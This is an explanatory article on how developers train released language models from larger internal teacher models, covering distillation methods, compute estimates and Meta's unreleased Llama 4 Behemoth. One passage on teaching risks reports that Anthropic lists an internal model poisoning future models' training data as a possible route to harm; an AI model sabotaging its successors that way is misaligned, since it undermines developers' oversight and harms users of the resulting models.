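# Releasing distilled models while frontier teachers stay internal

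## What it means to keep a teacher model internal

Some AI developers train a very large language model, use it to help train smaller ones, and release only the smaller ones to the public. Staff may keep using the large model internally or drop it once the smaller ones are trained. The smaller models appeal mainly because they answer faster and cost less to run. People outside the company may have no way to learn that the large model exists. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) provides the clearest public example. It announced two models trained with help from a much larger one, Llama 4 Behemoth. For most other developers, the evidence is indirect.

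### Tokens, parameters and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, the software picks one of those tokens, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

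In the simplest design, a model uses every parameter to process every token. Many large models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which part of the network is divided into many blocks, called experts, and a routing step sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are the active parameters. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the two models Meta released, has 400 billion parameters but only 17 billion active ones, because each token goes to one shared expert and one of 128 others. All 400 billion must be in memory, but the amount of arithmetic per token depends on the 17 billion. Comparing the sizes of two models therefore requires knowing which count each developer is quoting.

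Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Post-training then refines the model, either by further training on selected examples (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference.

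The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters (active ones, for a mixture-of-experts model) and D is the number of training tokens. Of the six operations per parameter per token, two are for the forward pass, which computes the predictions, and four are for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

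*UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to a list of small open models. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which would mean they used roughly sixty times as much compute.

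### Teachers and students

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They observed that training can use a huge amount of computation and need not happen in real time, whereas a product has to answer many users quickly. So they proposed training a cumbersome model to get as much as possible out of the data, then transferring what it had learned to a small one.

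Distillation can train a student model to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token, known as soft targets. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She poured the milk into the bowl". Given everything up to the last word, the teacher assigns a probability of 40% to "glass", 25% to "bowl", and 20% to "cup", and spreads the rest over other tokens. Ordinary training uses the text alone, so its target would be 100% for "bowl" and zero for everything else.

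Training moves the student's score for each token in proportion to the gap between the target and the student's current probability. If the student gives "glass" 10%, training on the plain text pushes that probability down towards zero, while training on the soft targets pushes it up towards 40%. "Glass" was a good continuation that the writer happened not to use, but the plain text doesn't show that.

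The effect can be large. Hinton and his co-authors trained a big network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network, when it also had to match the big one's soft targets, made 74. The comparison flatters distillation a little, since the small network that trained alone had none of the big one's safeguards against memorising its training images. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) reports a similar test on text, with two old and very small language models, GPT-2 medium as teacher and GPT-2 small as student. The student reached a given level of accuracy in fewer training steps than an identical model that learned from text alone, and it gained most on text where the next token was hard to predict. (Training steps do not include the cost of the teacher.)

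A student can also learn from the teacher's text alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the soft target then assigns 100% probability to the token the teacher produced, so distillation becomes ordinary fine-tuning on another model's text. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models this way, using worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) counts about 800,000 samples in that training set and assumes an average of 750 tokens each. That makes about 600 million tokens, compared with the 15.6 trillion that Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.

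Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote or chose. A model has much less influence when it chooses text than when it writes it. For example, when Meta prepared the fine-tuning data for Maverick, it had Llama models tag the easy examples and then threw out more than half the data.

Distilling a released model from an internal teacher is not unusual or improper. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, treats distillation within a company as authorised. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) contrasts this with adversarial distillation, in which an outsider trains a model on the outputs of someone else's model, often in breach of the terms of use.

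### Three questions and four cases

An unreleased teacher is a larger model that meets three conditions: it existed, it supplied training signal to a released model, and the public cannot use it. Cases that meet only some of these conditions are easy to mistake for an unreleased teacher.

| Case | Did it exist? | Did it teach a released model? | Can the public use it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
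| Unreleased teacher | Yes | Yes | No | Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth |
| Large teacher also on sale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which taught Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Restricted model with no proven teaching role | Yes | Not shown | No, selected customers only | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview |
| Abandoned large model | Yes | No, or not shown | No | Anthropic's "Model 1", loosely |

Behemoth is a clear case because Meta itself credited the quality of its two new models to distillation from Behemoth and said it was "not yet" releasing Behemoth, which was still training.

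Mythos Preview is harder to classify as an internal teacher. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a model that certain customers could use and that Anthropic's staff used heavily, including for "data generation". Anthropic names no student model, so the phrase could mean training data for a model on sale, or equally test questions or data for internal experiments.

Model 1 is an imperfect example of an abandoned model. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes it as broadly similar to the Mythos models and not expected to be widely deployed inside or outside the company, but that does not mean Anthropic has scrapped it. Anthropic also does not publish parameter counts, so calling one of its models "larger" than another is an inference. Size may also matter less than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly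 from post-training and from extra computation during inference, so a developer's strongest teacher may not be its largest model.

Most disputes about hidden teachers are over whether an unreleased model was used to train another model. The existence of an unreleased model proves very little on its own. Anthropic told Axios that, as a standard part of research and development, it trains many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

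Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and "data generation", and the company has no plans to release it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) describes the last of these uses as "AI training data", which is a plausible interpretation but the outlet's own. Model 2 is an unreleased teacher if a model on sale has trained on that data, but not if the data went only into internal experiments. Public information doesn't establish which is true, so for now it is sensible to call Model 2 an internal model with an unproven teaching role.

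The answers can also change over time, so each needs a date. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations. Two months later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to everyone, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Meta, by contrast, aborted Behemoth before release because it performed poorly, according to *Llama 4*, the personal notes of computing specialist Glenn K. Lockwood. If so, Behemoth is an abandoned product as well as an unreleased teacher. But Scout and Maverick had already learned from it, so the label "abandoned large model" is best kept for models that never taught a publicly available one.

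### Why the distinction matters

When a developer keeps the teacher internal, buyers can't run it and the student on the same work to decide whether the larger model is worth its price. They have to rely on the developer's claims about the teacher. Meta said Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model, on several science and mathematics benchmarks, but only Scout and Maverick could be downloaded on the day of the announcement. A buyer who took "not yet" as a promise of release and planned around Behemoth would have been disappointed.

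Forecasters can also underestimate the compute behind a student if they count only its own training run. Suppose a student with 10 billion active parameters is trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, its student-only compute, which excludes any teacher, is 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If its teacher had 200 billion active parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens, the teacher's training took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The lineage compute, meaning the student's training plus that of the teachers it learned from, is then about 21 times the student-only figure.

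Distillation takes additional compute if the teacher has to process all of the student's training text to produce soft targets. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) counts this as a separate term, 2 FLOP per teacher parameter per token. In the made-up example, that is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly seven times the student's own run. The formula leaves out the compute used to create the teacher, which is reasonable for researchers who use an existing teacher but would mislead someone estimating how much compute a company needed to get its product.

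A hidden teacher can also distort judgements about progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs a capable teacher. But if the teacher is hidden, the student may well be the best model that anyone outside the developer has seen. An observer who knows only the student would credit a modest training run with an advance that came from a much larger one.

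Regulators have to decide which model a rule applies to. A rule that takes effect when a company releases a model will never cover a teacher that stays internal, however capable it is. A rule based on training compute may cover the teacher but not the student, or neither if nobody outside the company knows about the larger training run. The company may also be using the teacher every day in its own work, which is called internal deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out internally deployed systems as an area where outsiders know especially little.

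Teaching also creates a risk, because a teacher that never leaves the company could still harm the public through a student. Anthropic lists poisoning future models' training data among the ways Mythos Preview might contribute to serious harm. A regulator who examined only the released student would have to find the resulting flaw without access to the teacher that introduced it.

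## How a large model is used to train a smaller one

Some methods for training a small model (the student) from a large one (the teacher) need only the teacher's text, while others need its output probabilities or even its parameters. The methods also differ in how much compute they use. For each token, running the teacher takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training the student takes about 6. Running the teacher over the training text therefore takes more compute than training the student on it once the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student.

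### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation in its original form trains the student on soft targets. The last step of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and a formula known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, q_i is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution. At a temperature of 2, for example, probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% become roughly 70%, 22% and 7%.

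Much of what a confident teacher has learned is in the ratios between very small probabilities. A network might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. Those ratios show which 2s look like which other digits, but probabilities so close to zero barely affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore used a high temperature for both networks during distillation and returned the student to a temperature of 1 afterwards. In one test, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected its bias against 3s, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

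The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, combines the soft targets with the ordinary "hard" label:

Loss = λ × T² × C_soft + (1 − λ) × C_hard

C_soft is −Σ p_i ln q_i, where p_i is the teacher's probability for token i and q_i is the student's, both at temperature T. C_hard is −ln q, where q is the student's probability, at temperature 1, for the token that comes next in the text. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. Raising the temperature reduces the soft targets' influence by a factor of about T², and multiplying by T² cancels this reduction.

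Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, the temperature was 1, and the text read "She poured the milk into the bowl".

| Last word | Teacher | Student | Push from soft targets | Push from the text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| bowl | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| cup | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Each push is the target minus the student's probability. C_soft is −(0.5 ln 0.2 + 0.3 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.28. A student that matched the teacher exactly would still score 1.03, because the teacher's own prediction is uncertain. The other 0.25 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Training can remove only this part. C_hard is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. With λ at 0.9, the loss is 0.9 × 1.28 + 0.1 × 0.51 = 1.20, and the combined push is +0.25 on "glass", −0.23 on "bowl" and −0.02 on "cup". The student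 becomes less likely to predict "bowl", even though "bowl" is the word in the text, because its 60% was above the combined target of 37%.

Developers disagree about how to mix hard labels and soft targets. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with a small weight on the hard label. NVIDIA gave the hard label a 10% weight when it distilled Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, to preserve some signal for rare tokens, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral dropped the hard label after finding that soft targets alone beat a tuned mix.

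The developer can run the teacher alongside the student or store the teacher's probabilities in advance. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out that with stored probabilities the teacher doesn't have to run during training, but the files can be enormous. Mistral's vocabulary has 131,000 tokens. At two bytes per probability, the full soft targets for a trillion tokens of text would fill about 260 petabytes. NVIDIA used only the teacher's 128 highest-scoring tokens at each position, plus one entry for all the remaining probability. Storing that much would take less than a petabyte, but keeping too few tokens can make the student worse.

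Meta uses "codistillation" to mean producing the soft targets while the teacher is still in pretraining. The teacher has to predict every token of its training text anyway, so if the student trains on the same text, the developer can reuse those predictions instead of running the teacher again. However, the early targets come from a teacher that is only partly trained. Only the organisation that runs the teacher's pretraining can use this method, as Meta did with Behemoth.

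### Training on the teacher's text

A simpler method uses only the teacher's text. The developer collects prompts, samples the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Each token in those answers is a single draw from the teacher's distribution. In the milk example, half the samples would end in "glass", so a large enough collection conveys the same probabilities as the soft targets, though any one sample conveys much less.

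The teacher uses 2N FLOP for every token it writes, and writing is slow because it must finish each token before starting the next. But the developer can reuse the text for any number of students. In *On-Policy Distillation*, a write-up from the American AI company Thinking Machines, an 8-billion-parameter student reached 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after training on answers to 400,000 prompts. Writing the answers took about 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP, and training on them took 3.8 × 10^20. Progress slowed as the dataset grew, and the company estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts.

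Because the student needs only the text a teacher writes, the teacher can come from another company. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA used three models from Chinese developers: Kimi K3 wrote solutions in mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote proofs, and GLM-5.2 wrote competitive-programming answers. The choice of teacher affected how many passes through the data were useful. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was the main teacher of an earlier model, gains mostly stopped after one pass, whereas with Kimi K3 they continued over several. NVIDIA suggests this may be because Kimi's reasoning is more concise and a small student needs to see it more than once.

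The weakness of this method is that the student is trained only on text that the teacher wrote. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from a kind of text that was not in its training, and the errors can compound.

### Scoring what the student writes

On-policy distillation deals with that problem by letting the student write. It repeats four steps:

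1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the whole answer in one forward pass, which gives its probability for each token the student chose.
3. Training raises the probability of tokens that the teacher rated as more likely than the student did, and lowers the others.
4. The updated student writes new answers.

The score for a token is the teacher's log probability minus the student's. In the milk example, a student that wrote "bowl" would score ln 0.3 − ln 0.6 = −0.69, and one that wrote "glass" would score +0.92. Maximising the average score minimises the reverse KL divergence, Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i), which weights each token by the student's probability. The soft-target loss above minimises the forward version, which weights each token by the teacher's probability.

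Thinking Machines illustrates the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as an arithmetic problem. The scoring gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began this mistaken reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have given the whole attempt a single score, without showing where it went wrong.

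This method can save a lot of compute because the student, which takes less compute to run than the teacher, writes the text. The company took its student from 60% to 70% with about 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP for the teacher and 8.2 × 10^19 for the student. That is about 30 times less than the estimated compute for reaching 70% with more teacher-written text, or 9 times less if the text already exists. (The run used an 8-billion-parameter teacher, but the estimate counts compute for a 32-billion-parameter one.) The comparison depends on an extrapolation, but Alibaba's Qwen team also found large savings when it compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and reached 74.4% on the same competition, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 and reached 67.6%.

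The method needs at least one score from the teacher for each token the student writes. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained with only that score. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) argues that scoring only the chosen token gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable, so DeepSeek compared the full probability distributions instead. To avoid storing the teacher's distributions, it saved the output of the teacher's last internal layer and recomputed the probabilities when needed. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a small document-reading model, also reports that comparing several candidate tokens worked better overall than scoring one.

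### Writing and checking training data

A teacher can also prepare a student's training data by translating and checking existing documents instead of answering prompts. For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA had Google's Gemma 4 model translate English documents into twelve Indian languages. The same model then scored each translation against its source from 0 to 100. NVIDIA kept translations that scored at least 75 and had the model rewrite and recheck the rest. A different translation model handled ten more languages, and the full collection came to about 2.83 trillion tokens.

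This kind of work needs only text from the teacher, though sometimes a lot of it. NVIDIA cut the compute needed for translation from 0.835 to 0.335 GPU-hours per million tokens of English input. At the lower rate, translating the 1.36 trillion input tokens listed for the twelve main languages would take roughly 450,000 GPU-hours, before any checking or rewriting. Nemotron 3.5 Super used very little of the translated text. Its extra training included about 10 billion tokens of Indian-language text, some of it natural, and its scores on five tests in those languages rose by 5 to 10 percentage points. NVIDIA acknowledges that a model that grades its own translations may be biased towards them.

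### What a customer cannot copy

A customer who sees only text can train a model on the teacher's answers and use the teacher to write or grade data. Recovering the soft targets is much harder. The customer would need about 10,000 samples to estimate a 1% probability with a typical error of a tenth of its value, for just one token at one position in one text. On-policy distillation is harder still, because it needs the teacher's probabilities for text written by the customer's student model. A service that returned probabilities along with text would narrow the gap between customer and developer, but the developer can get all the teacher's probabilities for any text.

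The developer also has the teacher's parameters, so the student can start as a cut-down copy of the teacher. Mistral did this with its Ministral 3 family. It narrowed the layers of a 24-billion-parameter model to reduce it to 14 billion, then trained the smaller model on the original's soft targets. It cut the model again to 8 billion, removing whole layers as well as narrowing them, and repeated the process to reach 3 billion. The models needed between 1 and 3 trillion training tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3, which performed about as well at similar sizes.

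Access to every version of the teacher also helps. Mistral compared two internal versions of its larger Mistral Medium 3, one with only supervised fine-tuning and one with further training on human preferences. The second was always a substantially better teacher for fine-tuning. An outsider can't run that comparison if the developer sells only the final version.

### Why a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student

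In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested whether the best available teacher gives the best student. They used models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. One set of experiments fixed six teachers and varied the size and training data of the students, another fixed four students and varied the teachers, and a third combined ten teachers with students of five sizes. Every student learned from soft targets alone, at a temperature of 1.

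They measured each model by its cross-entropy, the average of −ln q for the token that actually came next in text the model hadn't seen. Lower is better. Their Equation 8 predicts the student's cross-entropy:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁) × (A / N_S^α′ + B / D_S^β′)^γ′

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L_S | Cross-entropy of the student after distillation |
| L_T | Cross-entropy of the teacher |
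| L̃_S | Cross-entropy the same student would reach by training on the same amount of plain text |
| N_S | The student's parameters, leaving out those that only represent the vocabulary |
| D_S | Number of tokens in the student's distillation |
| A, B, α′, β′, γ′ | Positive constants for how size and data help the student imitate the teacher |
| c₀, c₁ | Positive constants for how much harder a better teacher is to imitate |
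| d₁, f₁ | Positive constants for where that relationship changes (when L_T / L̃_S equals d₁) and how sharply |

In the equation, the student's error is the teacher's error plus an imitation gap. A better teacher has a lower error but is harder for the student to imitate, so the gap grows. As the teacher improves, the student improves at first, but past a certain point the gap grows by more than the teacher's error falls and the student gets worse, an effect called the capacity gap. A student that is larger or trains for longer reaches this point only with a better teacher. Two teachers with the same cross-entropy teach equally well, even if one is much bigger.

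The equation fits the experiments to within about 1%, but the experiments used models far smaller than the largest commercial ones and measured how well they predict web text, not how useful they are. Using the equation to calculate the best teacher for a frontier product would be rash. The effect does appear in real products, though. Mistral found that its 14-billion-parameter student learned more in pretraining from the 24-billion-parameter teacher than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. In post-training, however, the students benefited more from the stronger teacher.

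Other 2026 papers also suggest that a stronger teacher does not always train a better student. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) cites a finding by Lu and Liu that, in pretraining, a teacher with more parameters or more training can stop helping the student or start to hurt it. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in on-policy distillation, a teacher with higher benchmark scores can still teach badly if its way of reasoning overlaps too little with the student's. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts that the capacity gap exists when students learn from written reasoning, but questions whether the usual tests show how much it matters in deployment.

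A very large internal teacher therefore does not guarantee a better small model, at least in pretraining. Distilling in steps, from each size to the next one down, may work better. NVIDIA distilled each Nemotron 3.5 model from the next size up. Ultra, the largest, was the teacher for Super, and the previous version of Super was the teacher for Lightning.

### Recipes published in 2026

Most of the detailed public recipes come from developers that release their models' parameters. According to Hugging Face's overview *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), many of them use distillation to combine skills in one model rather than to shrink it. Reinforcement learning on one skill tends to damage others, so developers train a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then distill all the specialists into one student. DeepSeek replaced an entire stage of reinforcement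 learning with this method. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes NVIDIA's version for its flagship model.

| Recipe | Teachers | How the student learns |
|---|---|---|
| *Ministral 3* | A 24-billion-parameter model in pretraining; Mistral Medium 3 in fine-tuning | Soft targets |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | More than ten specialists | On-policy, with full probabilities |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | More than ten specialists | On-policy |
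| *Motif 3* | Seven specialists | On-policy, with one probability per token |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | The next-larger Nemotron; also specialists for Super | Soft targets, then on-policy for Super |
| *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* | Five specialists of 4 billion parameters each, for a student of 0.8 billion | On-policy, with several candidate tokens |

Hugging Face observes that the specialists are usually the same size as the student and start from the same base model. OvisOCR3 is an exception. The teacher can even be an earlier version of the student, as in the final stage of GLM-5's training. For Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5, the teacher was the same model with a hint added to its prompt.

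A developer's statement that it used distillation does not establish that it has a larger model, since the teachers may be specialists no larger than the student. These specialists are often unreleased too. NVIDIA's list of released Nemotron 3.5 models, for instance, does not include the specialists that taught Super. Because those specialists are not larger than Super, their existence is little evidence of how far the company's internal capabilities exceed those of its public products.

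### What the student loses

Factual knowledge suffers most clearly. Mistral published scores for the Ministral 3 models and their teacher, all measured before post-training:

| Test | Teacher (24B) | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 |
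| MATH (competition mathematics) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |

The smallest student scored a quarter lower than its teacher on TriviaQA but higher on MATH. This is probably partly due to which version of the teacher was used for training. In a separate test, Mistral found that using a post-trained teacher greatly improved a student's mathematics but barely changed its factual knowledge.

Size alone explains some of the loss of facts. DeepSeek-V4 has a Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters and a Flash version with 284 billion. Before post-training, they scored almost the same on DROP, a test of reasoning about a passage (88.7 and 88.6). On SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts, Pro scored 55.2 and Flash 30.1. This suggests that a small model can store fewer facts however it learns, though the comparison was not between a teacher and its student.

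The training method can worsen a smaller model's loss of factual knowledge. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) fine-tuned one teacher on 809 questions about 2026 and another on competition mathematics. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter student from each teacher, using on-policy distillation with reverse KL. The first teacher answered 84.6% of the factual questions, but its student's score fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. The mathematics teacher scored 43.8%, and its student improved from 17.4% to 23.9%.

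To find the cause, they ran artificial tests in which the "facts" were random tables of digits, which a model could only memorise. Switching from reverse to forward KL raised recall of new facts from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another. Whether the student or the teacher had written the text made almost no difference.

If the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the student gives it 0.1%, forward KL pushes the answer's logit up by about 0.9, the difference between the two. Reverse KL weights the push by the student's probability, which makes it about a hundred times weaker. A method that scores only the tokens the student writes would almost never reinforce the answer, because the student rarely writes it.

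Reverse KL can also make a student's answers less varied. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) found that it gave higher average accuracy than forward KL but left less room for later improvement. In one comparison on a mathematics test, the accuracy of a student distilled with reverse KL fell from about 45% to 36% during reinforcement learning, while that of a student distilled with forward KL rose from about 40% to 45%. A developer that plans to keep training the student may therefore prefer forward KL, despite its lower initial accuracy.

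Heavy cuts to the teacher can damage reasoning as well. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examined a model that NVIDIA made by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and training the rest by distillation on about 94 billion tokens. The model kept only 49% of the original's score on school mathematics problems and 34% on a programming test. Some of the loss was recoverable, since NVIDIA got better results with later fine-tuning that the released model had not received.

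With later training, the smaller model can outperform the larger one on a particular task. After its full post-training, Nemotron 3.5 Super scored 51.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. It outscored Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has about 4.6 times as many active parameters and whose base model was used to train Super.

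## Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth and the models it taught

On 5 April 2025, Meta announced three Llama 4 models and released two of them, Scout and Maverick, for anyone to download. It previewed the third, Behemoth, as their teacher and gave no release date. Twenty months later, Behemoth is still unreleased, and Meta's newest models belong to a different family, Muse.

### The three models

Meta gave the models' sizes in its announcement. Its model card for Scout and Maverick also lists the amount of data and chip time used to train each one (Meta, 2025).

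| | Behemoth | Maverick | Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Nearly 2 trillion | 400 billion | 109 billion |
| Active parameters | 288 billion | 17 billion | 17 billion |
| Experts | 16 | 128 | 16 |
| Pretraining tokens | See below | About 22 trillion | About 40 trillion |
| Pretraining GPU-hours | Not published | 2.38 million | 5.0 million |
| Available to download | No | Yes | Yes |

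Scout and Maverick do about the same amount of arithmetic per token, but Maverick needs nearly four times as much memory. Scout can run on a single NVIDIA H100, a standard AI chip at the time, if the user compresses its parameters to 4 bits each. Maverick needs a server with several H100s.

Meta pretrained Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits instead of the more usual 16. The run took roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP by the 6ND rule, assuming 30 trillion training tokens. Directly after describing Behemoth's pretraining, Meta wrote that its "overall data mixture" came to more than 30 trillion tokens. That figure is probably close to Behemoth's own count, but it doesn't match the count for either student model.

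### How Meta says it taught Maverick

Behemoth has 17 times as many active parameters as either student. Running it once over a student's training text would therefore take 5.6 times as much compute as training the student on that text. Codistillation avoids most of this computation. Meta says it could reuse predictions from Behemoth's pretraining for most of the student's data. It ran extra forward passes through Behemoth only for new text added to the student's training.

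The saving in compute was large. Meta reports that each GPU performed 390 trillion operations per second during Behemoth's pretraining. At that speed, separate Behemoth forward passes over all 22 trillion of Maverick's training tokens would have taken about 9 million GPU-hours. The model card lists only 2.38 million GPU-hours for Maverick, a figure that almost certainly excludes most of Behemoth's computation.

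Meta also changed the balance between soft targets and hard labels during training, so the same sentence can push the student in opposite directions at different times. In the milk example, a soft-target weight of 0.9 lowered the student's 60% probability for "bowl". With a weight of 0.1, the combined target would be 93%, and training would raise the student's probability.

Meta did not publish its schedule for weighting the plain text against Behemoth's predictions, or say whether the weight shifted toward Behemoth or toward the text. An obvious schedule would rely on the text early, while Behemoth's predictions were still poor, and on Behemoth later.

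The larger omission is that Meta gives no scores for a Maverick trained without Behemoth, though it credits codistillation with "substantial quality improvements". According to the model card, Maverick beat Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest earlier model, on competition mathematics before post-training (61.2 against 53.5) and roughly matched it on general knowledge. But Meta also changed the architecture, the data and much else between the two models, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the teacher.

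### Did Behemoth teach Scout too?

Meta is less specific about Scout. In the summary at the top of its announcement, it credits the quality of both Scout and Maverick to distillation from Behemoth, and it later calls Behemoth the perfect choice to teach "the smaller Llama 4 models". But when it explains the method, it names only Maverick as codistilled.

In the model card, Meta names no teacher for Scout or Maverick and mentions distillation only as something users may do with Llama 4's outputs. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades developers on disclosure, gave Meta credit in its *Meta Transparency Report* for naming the models that Llama 4 derives from. It based this on the announcement's summary, so the credit is not separate evidence about Scout. It gave Meta no credit for disclosing its training stages or its sources of synthetic data, so it remains unclear whether Behemoth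 also generated training text for the student models.

Scout's 40 trillion training tokens are also hard to explain. If Behemoth trained on little more than 30 trillion tokens, its pretraining could not have supplied fresh targets for all of Scout's. Meta would have had to repeat some text, run extra forward passes or train Scout partly on plain text, unless it taught Scout by another method. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the details of the distillation as undisclosed.

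Scout very probably learned from Behemoth, because Meta says it did and had little reason to make this up for one of the two models. How it learned is unknown, and we can't find out by comparing it with Maverick, the other student. Maverick scores higher, but it also has nearly four times as many total parameters, while Scout trained on almost twice as much data.

### Behemoth's scores

Meta compared Behemoth with GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, and said it beat all three on several tests of science and mathematics. VentureBeat's *Meta's answer to DeepSeek is here* lists the main scores, which can be set beside those on the students' model card:

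| Test | Behemoth | Maverick | Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 73.7 | 69.8 | 57.2 |
| MMLU Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 82.2 | 80.5 | 74.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.0 | Not listed | Not listed |

Meta compared Behemoth with models that answered directly, without first reasoning at length. Reasoning models were already available, and two of them, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1, did somewhat better than Behemoth on MATH-500, scoring 97.3 and 96.4. On GPQA Diamond, Behemoth beat R1 (71.5) but not o1 (75.7). VentureBeat also lists Behemoth as far behind both on MMLU, but it compares Behemoth's score on the harder MMLU Pro with the other models' scores on the original test.

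These were scores for an unfinished model that nobody outside Meta could run. They depend entirely on Meta's testing, which soon came under attack.

### The leaderboard dispute

In its announcement, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score came from what Meta called an "experimental chat version", not the version people could download.

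LMArena wrote in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, that Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised to appeal to human voters. It also changed its rules. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which cautions that the differences between models were often marginal.

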